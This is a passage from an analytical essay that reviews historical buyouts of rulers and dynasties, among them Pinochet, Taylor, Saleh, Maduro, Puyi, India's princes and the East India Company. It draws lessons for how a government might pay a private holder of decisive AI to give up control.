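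Democracies also broke down more often where loans were expected. Aidt and colleagues estimate that one more golden hello in the region during the previous year cut the odds that a democracy would survive by almost half. The regional results may be less precise than they appear, because the calculation divides the world into five regions, and the usual methods tend to understate uncertainty with so few groups. The effects weakened but remained statistically significant when the researchers allowed for differences between decades.

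The study recommends giving golden hellos only to new democracies, or making sure that autocratic elites get no benefit from them. Neither policy offers a ruler payment for leaving, and the second prevents it. The study is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a pension, but better evidence about a danger of paying for surrender more than once. If a former holder of decisive AI could regain control and expected the public to buy him out again, the prospect of a second payment would give him a reason to break the first agreement.

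## Autocrats who were offered a safe exit

Statistics on how many rulers ended up in prison rarely include what those rulers had been promised. The promises made to Augusto Pinochet of Chile, Charles Taylor of Liberia and Ali Abdullah Saleh of Yemen are public. All three gave up office in return for some kind of protection. Pinochet and Taylor later lost that protection, while Saleh kept his and helped to overthrow the government that had granted it.

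### Chile: terms written by the seller

Pinochet set most of the terms of his own exit from power in Chile. He had taken power in a coup in 1973, and his 1980 constitution scheduled a vote for 1988 on whether he should rule for another eight years. About 55% of voters said no. The opposition could then contest a presidential election if it accepted the constitution with some negotiated amendments. It did, and its candidate, Patricio Aylwin, became president in March 1990.

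Pinochet stayed on as commander of the army until March 1998, and Aylwin had no power to dismiss him. Pinochet then took a Senate seat for life, which came with a legislator's immunity from prosecution. A 1978 decree had already granted amnesty for most crimes of the dictatorship's first four and a half years, when most of the killings took place. The armed forces also received a tenth of the state copper company's export revenue, an arrangement much like the protected incomes in Fearon and Francois's model.

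Albertus and Menaldo count Chile's electoral system among the safeguards. Each district elected two members, and a party list won both seats only if it got at least twice as many votes as the next list. In a 1989 Senate race in Santiago, two opposition candidates got about 31% each, but one of them, Ricardo Lagos, lost to a drafter of the constitution who got 17%. The opposition still won 22 of the 38 elected seats, but the constitution added nine senators appointed by the old regime's institutions, so the right could outvote the opposition 25 to 22.

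The army guaranteed the bargain, and twice it reminded the government of this with shows of force. In December 1990, while Congress was investigating cheques worth about $3 million that the army had paid to Pinochet's eldest son, Pinochet ordered his troops to barracks on alert. In May 1993, when the case was active again, soldiers in combat dress gathered near the presidential palace. In 1995, Aylwin's successor, Eduardo Frei, asked the state's lawyers to drop the case, and they did.

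The army could not protect Pinochet abroad. British police arrested him at a London clinic in October 1998 at the request of a Spanish judge. In March 1999, Britain's highest court ruled that a former head of state has no immunity from prosecution for torture, though it limited the case to acts after late 1988, when the UN convention against torture became binding on Britain. Frei's government, which included many of Pinochet's old opponents, asked for his return. Britain released him on health grounds in March 2000, after holding him for more than 16 months, mostly under guard in a rented house.

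Pinochet's protection at home then failed too. In August 2000, Chile's Supreme Court removed his immunity as a senator by 14 votes to 6. The amnesty didn't block the case, because the judges accepted that a prisoner whose body nobody had found might legally still be a kidnap victim, so the crime had not ended by 1978. The courts halted that case when doctors diagnosed him with dementia, but others followed. In 2004, United States Senate investigators revealed that he had hidden millions of dollars at a Washington bank, which embarrassed many of his remaining supporters. He died in December 2006, aged 91, with several prosecutions under way and no conviction.

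Pinochet's position in Chile was already weakening before his arrest in London, though the arrest probably sped up the decline. A Chilean judge had opened an investigation in January 1998, nine months before the arrest, when Pinochet was about to give up command of the army. A judicial reform had also retired the oldest members of the Supreme Court, and younger officers had less reason to risk their careers for him.

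Neither side clearly cheated on the original bargain. Pinochet threatened the elected government but never overthrew it, and the government defended him abroad even when doing so was unpopular. He got eight safe years and then eight troubled ones. Chileans got elected governments, though the Senate had an unelected bloc until a 2005 reform, signed by President Ricardo Lagos, abolished the appointed and lifetime seats.

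### Liberia: a promise from one president

Charles Taylor had much less to bargain with. He had started a civil war in Liberia in 1989 and won the presidency in 1997, but by the summer of 2003 rebels were shelling the capital. That June, a court set up by the United Nations and the government of neighbouring Sierra Leone published an indictment that accused him of backing rebels in Sierra Leone's war.

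President Olusegun Obasanjo of Nigeria offered Taylor asylum, with American encouragement, on condition that he stayed out of Liberian politics. Taylor resigned on 11 August 2003 at a ceremony that three African presidents attended, and moved to a villa in the Nigerian city of Calabar. Obasanjo refused to give him up to the Sierra Leone court, but said he would consider a request from an elected Liberian government.

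Ellen Johnson Sirleaf won Liberia's next election, took office in January 2006 and asked Nigeria to hand over Taylor in March. Her country depended heavily on American aid, and many in Washington wanted him tried. Obasanjo, who was about to visit the White House, announced that Liberia was free to collect him. Taylor disappeared from his villa, and Nigerian officials caught him near the border with Cameroon on 29 March. He was in a cell in Sierra Leone that evening. The court moved his trial to The Hague for security, convicted him in 2012 of aiding and planning war crimes and crimes against humanity, and sentenced him to 50 years.

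Whether Nigeria broke its promise depends on what Taylor did in Calabar. Prosecutors and some governments accused him of phoning allies in Liberia and financing plots in the region, which would have breached the terms of his exile. He denied it, and no court settled the question. The deal had no arbiter for such accusations, so Obasanjo could decide for himself.

By 2006, President Obasanjo of Nigeria had good reasons to stop sheltering Taylor. In 2003, refusing to shelter him could have meant a battle for Monrovia. Now Liberia had thousands of UN peacekeepers, Taylor's army had gone, and nobody expected him to be able to restart the war. Sirleaf, Liberia's new president, had not promised Taylor anything. Obasanjo had little left to gain from his own promise, and Washington was pleased when he broke it.

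Accepting exile in 2003 may still not have been a mistake for Taylor. If he had stayed, the rebels would probably have captured or killed him, so even a doubtful promise of safety was an improvement. The exchange was excellent for Liberians, because his departure helped end a war that had killed perhaps 200,000 people, and the country has not returned to civil war. The outcome was less encouraging for later rulers who considered exile.

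### Yemen: a seller who kept his army

Saleh had ruled since 1978 when mass protests broke out in early 2011 and part of his army deserted him. The Gulf Cooperation Council, a bloc of six monarchies that includes Saudi Arabia, drafted terms for his departure. He seemed ready to sign three times but backed out each time. In June, a bomb in his palace mosque severely burned him. He signed in Riyadh in November, after the UN Security Council had urged him to accept.

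Under the deal, Saleh handed his powers to his vice president, Abdrabbuh Mansur Hadi, who then ran unopposed in the February 2012 election. In return, parliament passed a law in January that gave Saleh complete immunity for his time in office and gave narrower protection to officials who served under him. The Gulf states and the major powers on the Security Council backed the arrangement.

The new government kept its side of the deal and never put Saleh on trial. But the deal did not require him to leave the country, give up his party or return any money. He remained head of the party, which took half the seats in the cabinet. His son Ahmed commanded the Republican Guard, the best-equipped part of the army. Hadi broke up the Guard and sent Ahmed abroad as an ambassador in 2013, but many officers stayed loyal to the family. A United Nations panel later estimated that Saleh had amassed between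 $32 billion and $60 billion, which he could use to pay supporters.

Saleh used these assets to help the Houthis, an armed movement from the north that he had fought repeatedly as president. When they seized the capital in September 2014, units loyal to him stood aside or joined in. The Security Council did not freeze his assets or ban him from travelling until November. Early in 2015 the Houthis drove Hadi out, Saudi Arabia intervened, and a long war began. The UN Development Programme estimated that it had caused 377,000 deaths by the end of 2021, more than half from indirect causes such as hunger and disease. In December 2017, Saleh offered to change sides again and talk to the Saudis. The Houthis killed him two days later.

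Saleh received his whole payment at the start, so he had nothing left to lose by cheating. He then did roughly what the citizens in Acemoglu's model fear from a ruler paid in advance. His immunity covered only what he had done as president, so Hadi could in principle have prosecuted him for later helping the Houthis, but Hadi would have had to arrest a man whose troops were stronger than his own.

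Requiring exile and disarmament might have kept Saleh from coming back, but it might also have made him refuse to leave office. He hesitated for months over terms that demanded neither, and some of his rivals had soldiers of their own. He could reasonably have feared that they would kill him once his son lost command of the Guard. The forces that made him feel safe enough to leave office also allowed him to come back, which is the danger that Debs's model describes.

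### Gaddafi and Maduro refuse

Albertus and Menaldo recount that neighbouring countries and Western powers repeatedly urged Muammar Gaddafi to step down and seek asylum in 2011. He refused to leave Libya, and rebels killed him that October. Albertus and Menaldo attribute his refusal to the commitment problem. He had grounds for distrust, since the Security Council had already referred Libya to the International Criminal Court and Taylor was on trial in The Hague. But Gaddafi had also sworn on television to die in Libya as a martyr, so he may not have wanted to leave on any terms.

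His refusal looks foolish mainly because he lost. Bashar al-Assad of Syria turned down similar invitations in the same period and stayed in power for more than another decade before fleeing to Moscow.

The account of an offer to Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela rests on anonymous but fairly good sources. Reuters' *Trump rejected Maduro requests on call, options narrow for Venezuela leader* (2025) cites four people briefed on a phone call between Maduro and President Trump on 21 November 2025, after months of American military pressure. According to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency that relayed the story, Maduro asked for a full amnesty for himself and his family, the lifting of American sanctions and the closure of a case at the International Criminal Court. He also asked for sanctions relief for more than 100 officials and proposed that his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, run an interim government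 until new elections.

Trump refused most of this in a call that lasted under 15 minutes. StratNews Global's *Maduro Runs Out of Options After Failed Trump Call* reports that he gave Maduro a week to leave with his family for a destination of Maduro's choice. Trump declared Venezuela's airspace closed the day after the offer expired. In public, he confirmed only that they had spoken, according to bne IntelliNews' *US offers Maduro exit to Russia as Trump confirms talks*.

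IBTimes UK's *Trump–Maduro Call Rings With a 'Leave Now to Save Your Family' Warning*, a less reliable report, adds that Maduro offered free elections if he could keep control of the armed forces. If so, he wanted roughly what Pinochet had obtained, and the fate of Yemen's deal was a good reason to refuse the offer. The request for relief for 100 officials also fits Myerson's model, in which a ruler can't safely betray his captains.

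American forces captured Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, in Caracas on 3 January 2026 (The Spokesman-Review, *Federal judge in New York sets June 2027 trial date*) and took them to New York, where they pleaded not guilty to drug and weapons charges. Prosecutors have since accused both of conspiring to torture (The Rio Times, *US Prosecutors Say Maduro Has No Immunity*, 2026). The couple claim immunity, though Dodge (2026) thinks Maduro's claim will be hard to win (*U.S. Government Responds to Maduro’s Immunity Arguments*). The court had not ruled by the start of December 2026, and a hearing was due on the 17th. The trial is set for 14 June 2027 (UA.News, *New York prosecutors reject Maduro and his wife’s immunity claims*).

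Rodríguez became interim president anyway, within days of the raid. Prosecutors argue, among other things, that Venezuela could have claimed immunity for Maduro and has not. His own deputy leads that government, but she may not be free to help him. Swissinfo's *Julgamento de Maduro nos EUA terá início em 1º de junho* describes her as governing under pressure from Washington, which controls the country's oil exports. An autocrat cannot count on even a hand-picked successor to protect him if somebody else can dictate to her.

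### The Ibrahim Prize

These rulers bargained mainly over safety. The best-known attempt to use money alone to reward leaders for leaving office is the Ibrahim Prize for Achievement in African Leadership, which the Sudanese-British telecoms billionaire Mo Ibrahim established in 2006. Candidates must have led an African country's government, won office democratically, served the term the constitution allows and left within the past three years. According to the Mo Ibrahim Foundation (2020), they must also have shown exceptional leadership, which an independent committee judges.

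According to Campbell's *Yet Again, No Mo Ibrahim Prize Awarded*, a winner of the prize receives $5 million over ten years and then $200,000 a year for life, and can apply for another $200,000 a year for charitable work. If the instalments are equal and the winner lives another 25 years, the personal payments are worth about $5.1 million at the time of the award, assuming a 5% interest rate.

The prize solves one half of the double commitment problem. The money comes from a private foundation that takes no outside funds, so the next government can't stop the payments, and the foundation would damage its reputation by withholding them. But the prize offers no protection from prison or revenge, and it is tiny compared with what a corrupt ruler can take. The low estimate of Saleh's fortune is more than 6,000 times as large.

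By May 2023, the foundation had given the award seven times, including an honorary award to Nelson Mandela (Mo Ibrahim Foundation, 2023). The other winners were former presidents of Mozambique, Botswana, Cape Verde, Namibia, Liberia and Niger. The Liberian winner, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, had asked Nigeria to hand over Taylor. The committee found no winner for 2021 or 2022, or for 2024 (Mo Ibrahim Foundation, 2025).

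There is no good evidence that the prize has persuaded anyone to leave office. Joaquim Chissano of Mozambique, the first regular winner, stepped down in 2005, before it existed. The economist Jeffrey Frankel (2018), who views the prize favourably, pointed out in 2014 that the candidates up to then had served most of their time before it could have influenced them. His point applies less to later candidates. Sirleaf served nearly all of her 12 years with the prize on offer, and Mahamadou Issoufou of Niger served all ten of his. Issoufou's exit brought Niger's first peaceful transfer of power since independence in 1960, according to I-CONnect's *Beyond Term Limits*. But either leader might have left for other reasons, and soldiers overthrew Issoufou's successor in 2023.

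African leaders have not stopped trying to stay in power. Africa Is Country's *Mo Ibrahim does not have all the answers* (2021) counts 47 changes to presidential term limits in 28 countries between April 2000 and July 2018, and at least six failed attempts. The count starts years before the Ibrahim Prize, so it can't show whether the prize discouraged them. A proper test would compare leaders who had a realistic chance of winning the prize with similar leaders who had none, and check whether the gap in how often they left on time widened after 2006. So few leaders reach their term limits each year that even this test might not detect an effect.

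Ibrahim has become more worried. Africanews' *Mo Ibrahim alerte sur la montée des « hommes forts » en Afrique* (2026) reports his view that African leaders see strongmen rising elsewhere and ask why they shouldn't do the same. Ben Yedder (2026) suggests in *Evidence-based guide to quality African leadership* that the foundation's governance index, which scores countries on more than 90 indicators, may be a better measure of progress than the prize.

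The foundation presents the prize as an award for excellence and a way to keep good leaders useful after they retire, so it would be unfair to judge it as a failed bribe. Requiring excellence also makes the prize a poor incentive to leave office. A leader with a one-in-five chance of winning should value it at about $1 million, and one who has jailed opponents should value it at nothing. *Mo Ibrahim Recipients Governance and the IIAG*, a paper in a Harvard student journal, recommends making the criteria more explicit, which would at least let leaders estimate their chances. A buyout has to attract the people a prize committee would reject, because they are the most likely to stay in power.

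### Comfortable, supervised retirement

In The Globalist's *Golden Handcuffs* (2017), the political scientist Brian Klaas proposes exit terms for rulers who don't deserve a prize. Corrupt rulers who have not killed on a large scale could take a payoff and go free. The International Criminal Court would still try the worst offenders, such as those responsible for genocide. Rulers in between would get "golden handcuffs", under which other countries would guarantee their safety but take their assets and keep them under house arrest for a reasonably long time.

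Klaas's main example is Raoul Cédras, who led the military government of Haiti in the early 1990s. In 1994, with American troops about to invade, Cédras agreed to go, and the United States flew him to Panama and rented his houses in Haiti from him. Klaas thinks this was far too generous, because Cédras was in a weak position and his regime had killed thousands. He thinks that guaranteeing Cédras's life, but confiscating his assets and confining him, would have punished him without deterring him from stepping down.

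Restrictions of this kind would have removed most of what Saleh used to come back. A man under guard in another country, without his fortune, can't easily run a party or pay officers. But whoever guards a ruler can also hand him over, so supervision that protects the public better also requires the ruler to trust his guards more. Taylor's life in Calabar, in a villa that the Nigerian government provided, was already like supervised retirement, and it made him easy to find when Obasanjo changed his mind.

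Klaas would have the international community decide case by case how to treat each ruler, and he sees the resulting uncertainty as an advantage because despots would still fear punishment. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that generous exits encourage crime, but a ruler who doesn't know whether he will get comfortable exile or prison has a reason to stay in power. Klaas could address this by keeping the general policy vague, so that future rulers don't know what they might be offered, and spelling out the exact terms in each signed agreement.

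The scheme also relies on the ruler being weak. Cédras accepted his terms when an invasion was on the way, and a holder of decisive AI would have no comparable reason to accept house arrest. Supervision might be more acceptable if inspectors monitored the former holder's computers instead of restricting his travel.

### Claims that belong to the victims

A government that promises an autocrat immunity may be giving away something that belongs to his victims. Swissinfo reports that the families of five young men killed in Venezuela between 2017 and 2020 are suing Maduro in a Brooklyn court, alleging that he ordered an elite police unit to execute the men. If Trump had granted the amnesty Maduro wanted, he would have given up the chance of a criminal trial, which these families and thousands of others might have wanted more than anything the United States gained in return.

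Taylor's case shows the same difficulty across a border. The victims at his trial were mostly from Sierra Leone, and nobody had asked them whether he should be allowed to live in a villa in Nigeria. The arrangement brought peace to Liberia, but Sierra Leone's own war had already ended in 2002, so its people gained much less from the arrangement and lost the prospect of a trial.

The usual defence of immunity is that the people who would die if the ruler stayed also have claims. They can't sue, and nobody knows who they are, but they may far outnumber the ruler's existing victims. This argument is strong where a guarantee ends the killing, but weak for Yemen, where war broke out even though Saleh had received immunity.

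How a state grants immunity also matters. In Yemen, a parliament dominated by Saleh's party passed his immunity law in a single package and did not require him to admit anything. South Africa offered amnesty only to individuals who applied for it and fully disclosed politically motivated crimes to a commission, often with the victims' families in the room. The family of Steve Biko, an activist whom police had beaten to death, joined others in challenging the law, but the Constitutional Court ruled against them in 1996. Although the family had been outvoted rather than ignored, the law still took away their right to sue anyone granted amnesty for damages, as well as ruling out prosecution.

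Compensation can meet part of the victims' objection. The forfeited assets Klaas describes could go to victims, and a buyer could set aside a fund for them before paying the seller anything. Some victims would accept this, but others want a trial and regard the money as an insult. Victims who are left out of a deal can also challenge it, as Chilean exiles and their lawyers did by taking their complaints to Spain when the amnesty shut them out at home. This led to Pinochet's arrest. A guarantee that victims regard as illegitimate therefore protects the ruler less well.

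If an AI developer has not used its system against anyone, a government can pay it to give up control without bargaining away victims' claims. This adds to the case for buying early.

### Famous failures and quiet successes

Pinochet, Taylor and Saleh were each safe for as long as somebody with power had a reason to protect them. Pinochet was protected by the army he had commanded, Taylor by Nigeria's president, and Saleh by his own loyal troops and then the Houthis. The agreements they had signed included few provisions for cheating by either side. Nobody held part of Saleh's reward in escrow until he had stayed out of politics for, say, ten years, and no court could penalize Nigeria for giving Taylor up. These bargains failed where the models imply they would, but nobody had tried very hard to prevent it.

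These cases are also famous because they went wrong. An arrest in London or a killing outside Sanaa gets more international news coverage than a former dictator's quiet retirement. Cédras largely dropped out of sight after he reached Panama. Mengistu Haile Mariam, whose regime killed tens of thousands of Ethiopians, fled to Zimbabwe in 1991. An Ethiopian court convicted him of genocide in 2006 and later sentenced him to death, but Zimbabwe refused to send him back and kept protecting him after his host, Robert Mugabe, lost power in 2017. Many Ethiopians would not call this a success, but Zimbabwe kept its promise to him for decades and he did not return to power.

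Other successes may go unrecorded. A president who retires on schedule after a private assurance that nobody will investigate his family looks like any other retired president, and both sides have good reasons to keep the assurance secret. Offers that rulers privately refused are also missing from the record, so the hidden cases aren't all successes. A handful of famous bargains can show how a guarantee breaks but not how often this happens, and they probably make exits look more dangerous than they are.

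## Dynasties and a company that were paid to give up government

Pinochet, Taylor and Saleh bargained mainly over their safety. Others have given up power for a regular income, on written terms, so it is possible to check who paid and who cheated. The shareholders of the East India Company did so in 1833, China's Qing dynasty in 1912, and most of India's princes between 1947 and 1949. Only the shareholders received everything they had bargained for, and they were the group least able to take power back.

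### China: an allowance from a poor republic

By the end of 1911, a revolution had spread across much of China, and the Qing court had put General Yuan Shikai in charge of the government to suppress the revolt. Instead, he opened secret talks with the revolutionaries, who agreed to make him president if the dynasty gave up the throne. According to the Hong Kong educational site Chiculture, Yuan was eager for the presidency, the revolutionaries wanted Qing rule to end as soon as possible, and the court feared for the imperial family's safety. In late January 1912, a bomb killed Liangbi, a leading opponent of abdication, and dozens of Yuan's generals demanded a republic. Empress Dowager Longyu announced the abdication on 12 February on behalf of the emperor, Puyi, who had just turned six.

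The court won generous terms for giving up a throne it was about to lose. Under the agreement (text in Exploring Chinese History's *The Articles of Favorable Treatment*), the republic would pay Puyi four million taels of silver a year. He kept his title, his private property and his palace staff, though he could hire no new eunuchs. He could live in the Forbidden City for the time being and would later move to the Summer Palace. The republic also promised to guard the dynasty's tombs permanently. That February, the Press Association's *China's Peace Terms* reported that the Chinese would owe him courtesy but not fealty or obedience.

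The terms were less generous than they looked. The imperial guard corps passed to the republic's War Office, which left the court with only a palace bodyguard. The allowance would change from four million taels to four million dollars after a currency reform. A tael contained about 40% more silver than a dollar, so this would cut the allowance by more than a quarter. Puyi also fulfilled his whole side of the bargain on the first day. Yuan had wanted a voluntary abdication because it let him claim authority from the dynasty as well as from the revolution, and once he had the edict, the court had almost nothing left to offer him.

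The republic fell behind on the payments within about a year. It was short of money for everything, including its soldiers, and relied partly on foreign loans. The court sold and pawned palace treasures to cover its costs. In 1914, Yuan put a clause in a new constitution that made the abdication terms permanent, but that constitution lapsed when he died two years later. Exploring Chinese History also describes a supplementary agreement of December 1914, made after the two sides had fallen out over what the original terms meant. The court had gone on granting honours as if it still ruled, and it now agreed to stop, to use the republic's calendar and to obey its laws.

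The court then broke the bargain much more seriously. In the summer of 1917, Zhang Xun, a general still loyal to the dynasty, marched his troops into Beijing. On 1 July he put Puyi, now 11, back on the throne. The adults around Puyi accepted the throne on his behalf and issued edicts in his name. Republican troops retook the city on 12 July. The clauses that let Puyi keep his title, court and palace had left a complete monarchy in the middle of the capital, which any general could try to restore to power.

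The republic had good grounds for cancelling the agreement, but its leaders blamed Zhang and left the terms in force. Several of them had served the dynasty. Duan Qirui, who led the attack on Zhang, had been among the generals who demanded the abdication in 1912. At this point, the leaders may have protected Puyi more out of gratitude or embarrassment than because the agreement required it.

That protection ended when power passed to someone with no such ties. Feng Yuxiang, a general who had helped defeat the restoration, seized Beijing in October 1924. He needed popular support, and the settlement with the dynasty was unpopular. On 5 November his troops surrounded the Forbidden City and made Puyi accept new terms. Puyi lost his title and had to leave the palace that afternoon. His new allowance was half a million dollars a year, an eighth of the old one, but he seems never to have received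 it.

Within weeks Puyi had taken refuge in the Japanese legation. In 1928, soldiers looted the tombs of the Qianlong Emperor and Empress Dowager Cixi, which the republic had promised to guard. He later said the looting turned him finally against the republic. In 1932 Japan made him head of Manchukuo, the puppet state it had set up in Manchuria.

China probably didn't lose Manchuria because of its default, since the Japanese army had occupied most of the region before Puyi arrived, but the default gave Japan a willing figurehead. A foreign government might similarly place a high value on a former holder of decisive AI for what he knew about building the system, and a broken promise would give him a reason to accept an offer.

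### India: a promise in the constitution

About 554 princely states covered 48% of India's territory and held 28% of its people, according to the Supreme Court judgment *Shri Raghunathrao Ganpatrao vs Union Of India* (Pandian, 1993). Their rulers had accepted British supremacy, known as paramountcy, but kept varying amounts of control over their internal affairs. When the British left in August 1947, paramountcy ended and the states became legally independent.

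The princes gave up their power in two steps. In August 1947, almost all of them signed instruments of accession, which handed defence, foreign affairs and communications to the new Indian government. They received no pension for this. In later agreements, they gave up their remaining powers in return for a *privy purse*, a tax-free annual allowance that their heirs would inherit. The two rulers of Kurundwad Junior, a small state, made their agreement on 19 February 1948 and handed over the administration 18 days later.

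India already controlled the princes' defence and foreign relations when they bargained over their pensions, so it was much harder for them to refuse. A developer would be in a similar position if it gave a government control over its security before negotiating a price for the rest.

The purses came to about 58 million rupees a year, roughly $12 million at the exchange rate of the 1950s, and the amount would fall as heirs succeeded. V. P. Menon, the civil servant who handled much of the negotiation, thought this insignificant beside what the rulers had lost. Pandian quotes Menon's estimate that the states' cash balances came to 770 million rupees. If all of that passed to the new government, the princes in effect funded much of their own payments, since the money would have covered the purses for about 13 years.

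Vallabhbhai Patel, the minister in charge of the states, defended the payments in the Constituent Assembly in October 1949. He called them a small price for a bloodless revolution and said that the rulers had now done their part. He warned that failing to pay would be a breach of faith and endanger the stability of the new order. The assembly put the promise into the constitution. Article 291 made the purses a charge on the Consolidated Fund, the government's main account, so Parliament did not vote on them each year. Article 362 required lawmakers and officials to give "due regard" to the rulers' personal rights and privileges.

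### Whether the princes could have done better

Patel told the assembly that nothing had compelled the princes to merge their states with India, and that those who stayed out could have gone on drawing on their states' revenues. This was true in law, but most princes had less choice than it suggests. India surrounded many of the states, and campaigners inside them were demanding elected government. Britain had made clear it would not defend them. When the ruler of Hyderabad, the most populous state, held out for independence, the Indian army took the state in less than a week in September 1948.

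Some princes had more to lose by settling than others. Pandian notes that a few states, such as Mysore, Baroda and Travancore, were as well run as the neighbouring provinces, while the smallest could not carry out even the basic functions of government. The rulers of the smallest states therefore gave up very little for their pensions. Mysore's ruler gave up a functioning state, but keeping it would have meant years of resisting both India and his own subjects. A prince who resisted risked his pension and perhaps his life, though even Hyderabad's ruler received a purse after his defeat.

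India therefore paid the purses partly to buy the princes' power and partly out of kindness to people who had already lost. This makes the case less encouraging for a buyout of decisive AI. India could pay a low price because most princes could not refuse, whereas the holder of decisive AI would be the stronger party.

### How India stopped paying

The reasons for paying weakened as the new order became secure. The ruling Congress party's national committee called for an end to the purses in June 1967, a few months after an election in which several princes had campaigned against the party. Some princes sat in Parliament, and when the government introduced a bill to abolish the purses, P. K. Deo, a former ruler, opposed it as one of the original signatories of the agreements. The debate record of the Lok Sabha (1970), the lower house, shows that another member asked whether a beneficiary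 could object at all, and that the Speaker ruled he could.

The lower house passed the bill in September 1970, but changing the constitution required two-thirds of those voting in each house. On 5 September the upper house voted 149 to 75 in favour, one vote short. A few hours later, the president signed an order that withdrew recognition from every ruler in India, and the payments stopped at once. The constitution defined a ruler as someone the president recognised "for the time being", so the government reasoned that if he recognised nobody, it owed nobody a purse.

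The princes went to court and won. Shah (1970), in *H. H. Maharajadhiraja Madhav Rao Jiwaji ... vs Union Of India*, records that on 15 December nine of the eleven judges found the order illegal. The government had argued that the purses were political pensions, which it could change as policy required, and that it had inherited the British Crown's paramountcy over the princes. It also relied on Article 363, which barred the courts from hearing disputes about the old agreements.

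Chief Justice Hidayatullah answered that the president could decide which claimant was the ruler of a state, but not that no state had a ruler. Rulers were now Indian citizens, so the government could not use the Crown's old powers against them. He treated Article 291 as a constitutional promise separate from the agreements, so Article 363 didn't bar the claim. He also held that a purse became the ruler's property once Parliament had authorised the year's spending.

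The judgment is good evidence that a court can enforce a pension against a government that badly wants to stop paying. Acemoglu's model leaves out this kind of enforcement. But the court could protect the princes only as long as the constitution was not amended. On the day of the ruling, members of the upper house were already asking whether the government would try new legislation or call an election (Rajya Sabha, 1970).

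Prime Minister Indira Gandhi called an election, and in March 1971 her party won more than two-thirds of the seats in the lower house. Parliament then passed the Twenty-sixth Amendment, which removed both articles, abolished the purses and extinguished "all rights, liabilities and obligations" connected with them. It became law on 28 December. The surviving ruler of Kurundwad Junior and the heir of Mysore challenged the amendment, arguing that the guarantees belonged to the constitution's basic structure, the core that Indian courts do not let Parliament remove. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge in 1993.

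The constitutional guarantee had lasted almost 22 years. At the original rate, the princes would have received about 128 crore rupees in that time, but the true figure must be somewhat lower because the purses shrank as heirs succeeded. They still received most of what the promise was worth, since at an interest rate of 5%, the first 22 years make up about two-thirds of the value of a perpetual payment. The princes' share was probably higher, because rising prices and further successions would have made the later payments worth less. An elderly ruler who died in 1965 was unaffected when the payments ended, but his grandson lost an income that he may have planned his life around.

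Defaulting saved the government well under 1% of its budget. It presented abolishing the purses as a matter of equality, and the policy was popular. Their small size did not protect the purses, which stayed conspicuous because they went to famous people for having been born into ruling families. Fewer than 300 people received them, and the princes no longer had armies.

The princes themselves kept to the agreements. None seriously tried to take back a state, though several won elections, which the agreements did not forbid. A buyer of decisive AI would have to decide beforehand whether a former holder could run for office, or spend his payment on candidates who would give him influence again.

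### The East India Company's weak hand

By 1833 the East India Company, a London trading company, ruled most of India. It governed about 100 million people, had its own army, and held a monopoly on British trade with China. It governed under a charter that Parliament renewed for limited periods, and the current one was due to expire in April 1834.

The shareholders could not have earned much from trade alone. Lord Lansdowne, a government minister, gave the figures to the House of Lords in a speech printed in Hansard, the parliamentary record (*HL Deb 05 July 1833 vol 19 cc155-210*). The Company's profits at Canton had fallen from about 1.12 million dollars in 1823 to 0.68 million in 1832. Private merchants had raised their exports from India to China from 6 million dollars in 1814 to almost 17 million in 1831–32. Lansdowne was arguing for an end to the monopoly, so he had reason to choose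 unflattering numbers, but nobody in the Commons defended the monopoly.

Parliament could not simply end the monopoly, because profits on tea had been helping to pay for the government of India. Nor could it easily separate the Company's business property from the property of the state, because the Company had bought tea with Indian taxes and paid for wars with trading profits. In *Government of India*, a speech of 10 July 1833, the historian and politician Macaulay compared the Company to a treasurer who has mixed a charity's money with his own until he no longer knows whether he owes the charity or the charity owes him. He calculated that India would have to pay £11 million more than under the proposed settlement if the Company's keenest supporters were right about who owned what, and that the Company would be ruined if its fiercest enemies were right.

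A buyer could face a similar problem with an AI company that had used public money, government data or state security services to build its system. The company might be unable to say which part of the system's value belonged to its shareholders. Macaulay accepted a compromise that left such a question unresolved. He admitted that he could not prove the compromise fair, but thought it enough that nobody could prove it unfair.

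### The dividend and the fund behind it

The *Government of India Act, 1833* ended the Company's China monopoly on 22 April 1834 and required it to close its commercial business and sell the assets. The Company continued to govern India until 1854, supervised by a board in London, but had to hold all its property in trust for the Crown, for the service of the Indian government. The shareholders gave up any claim to profit from that property except their dividend, which the British Parliament fixed at 10.5% on £6 million of stock, or £630,000 a year. Macaulay pointed out that they had received the same dividend for forty years.

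Parliament could end the dividend after April 1874 by buying it out. In June 1833, The Spectator gave the price as £100 for every £5 5s of annual dividend, or £12 million in total. The shareholders also gained the right to demand this price if they lost the government of India after the twenty years. This would have protected them if a later government had tried to make the stock worthless without formally cancelling it.

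Parliament also backed the promise with £2 million from the sale of the Company's commercial assets, which it put into a *guarantee fund* to grow with interest. If Indian revenues failed to cover a dividend, the Company could borrow against the fund. At the end of the forty years, the fund would go towards the £12 million.

Ministers had first offered £1.2 million for the fund. The directors asked for about £3 million, which was more than a bargaining position. Suppose the fund earned 3.5% a year, about what British government stock paid at the time.

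| Starting fund | Value after 40 years at 3.5% | Share of the £12 million price |
|---|---|---|
| £1.2 million (first offer) | £4.8 million | 40% |
| £2 million (agreed) | £7.9 million | 66% |
| £3 million (directors' request) | £11.9 million | 99% |

The directors wanted a fund that would pay off the shareholders without help, but ministers provided one that would need either higher interest rates or a contribution from India. The initial £2 million covered only about three years of dividends, but the fund grew every year while the time it had to cover got shorter. At the same 3.5%, it would have covered more than seven years of dividends by 1858.

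The fund was not fully independent of the buyer. The commissioners who managed Britain's national debt held it, and Parliament could have ordered them to give it back. A fund the buyer controls makes a default more awkward and visible, but it is weaker than escrow with a third party the buyer cannot command.

### Who paid

British taxpayers paid nothing, because the dividend came from Indian revenues. Charles Grant, the minister in charge, said this placed no extra burden on Indians, since the assets the Company handed over were worth at least as much. The Spectator disagreed a week after its first report, and complained that the settlement added £12 million to India's national debt.

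Macaulay conceded that Indian revenues would have to cover any shortfall. He hoped there would be none, and said that even at worst India would pay the Company less each year than it already paid to a single powerless prince, such as the titular King of Delhi. The whole dividend was about 3% of India's revenue, which he put at £20 million a year. Whether the assets covered the dividend depends on how the tangled accounts are divided, a question Parliament had decided not to settle.

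Indians had no vote on the settlement, and some of the shareholders who did were uneasy about it. At the shareholders' meetings in the spring of 1833, some objected in a proposed amendment to making the annuity a burden on the people of India. Another amendment would have let the shareholders put their money into British government securities instead. Neither passed. The settlement succeeded as a contract between Parliament and the shareholders, but Indians paid for it. In a buyout of decisive AI, the governments that negotiate might likewise promise a share of income that belongs to people in other countries, or to people not yet born.

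### Losing the government and keeping the income

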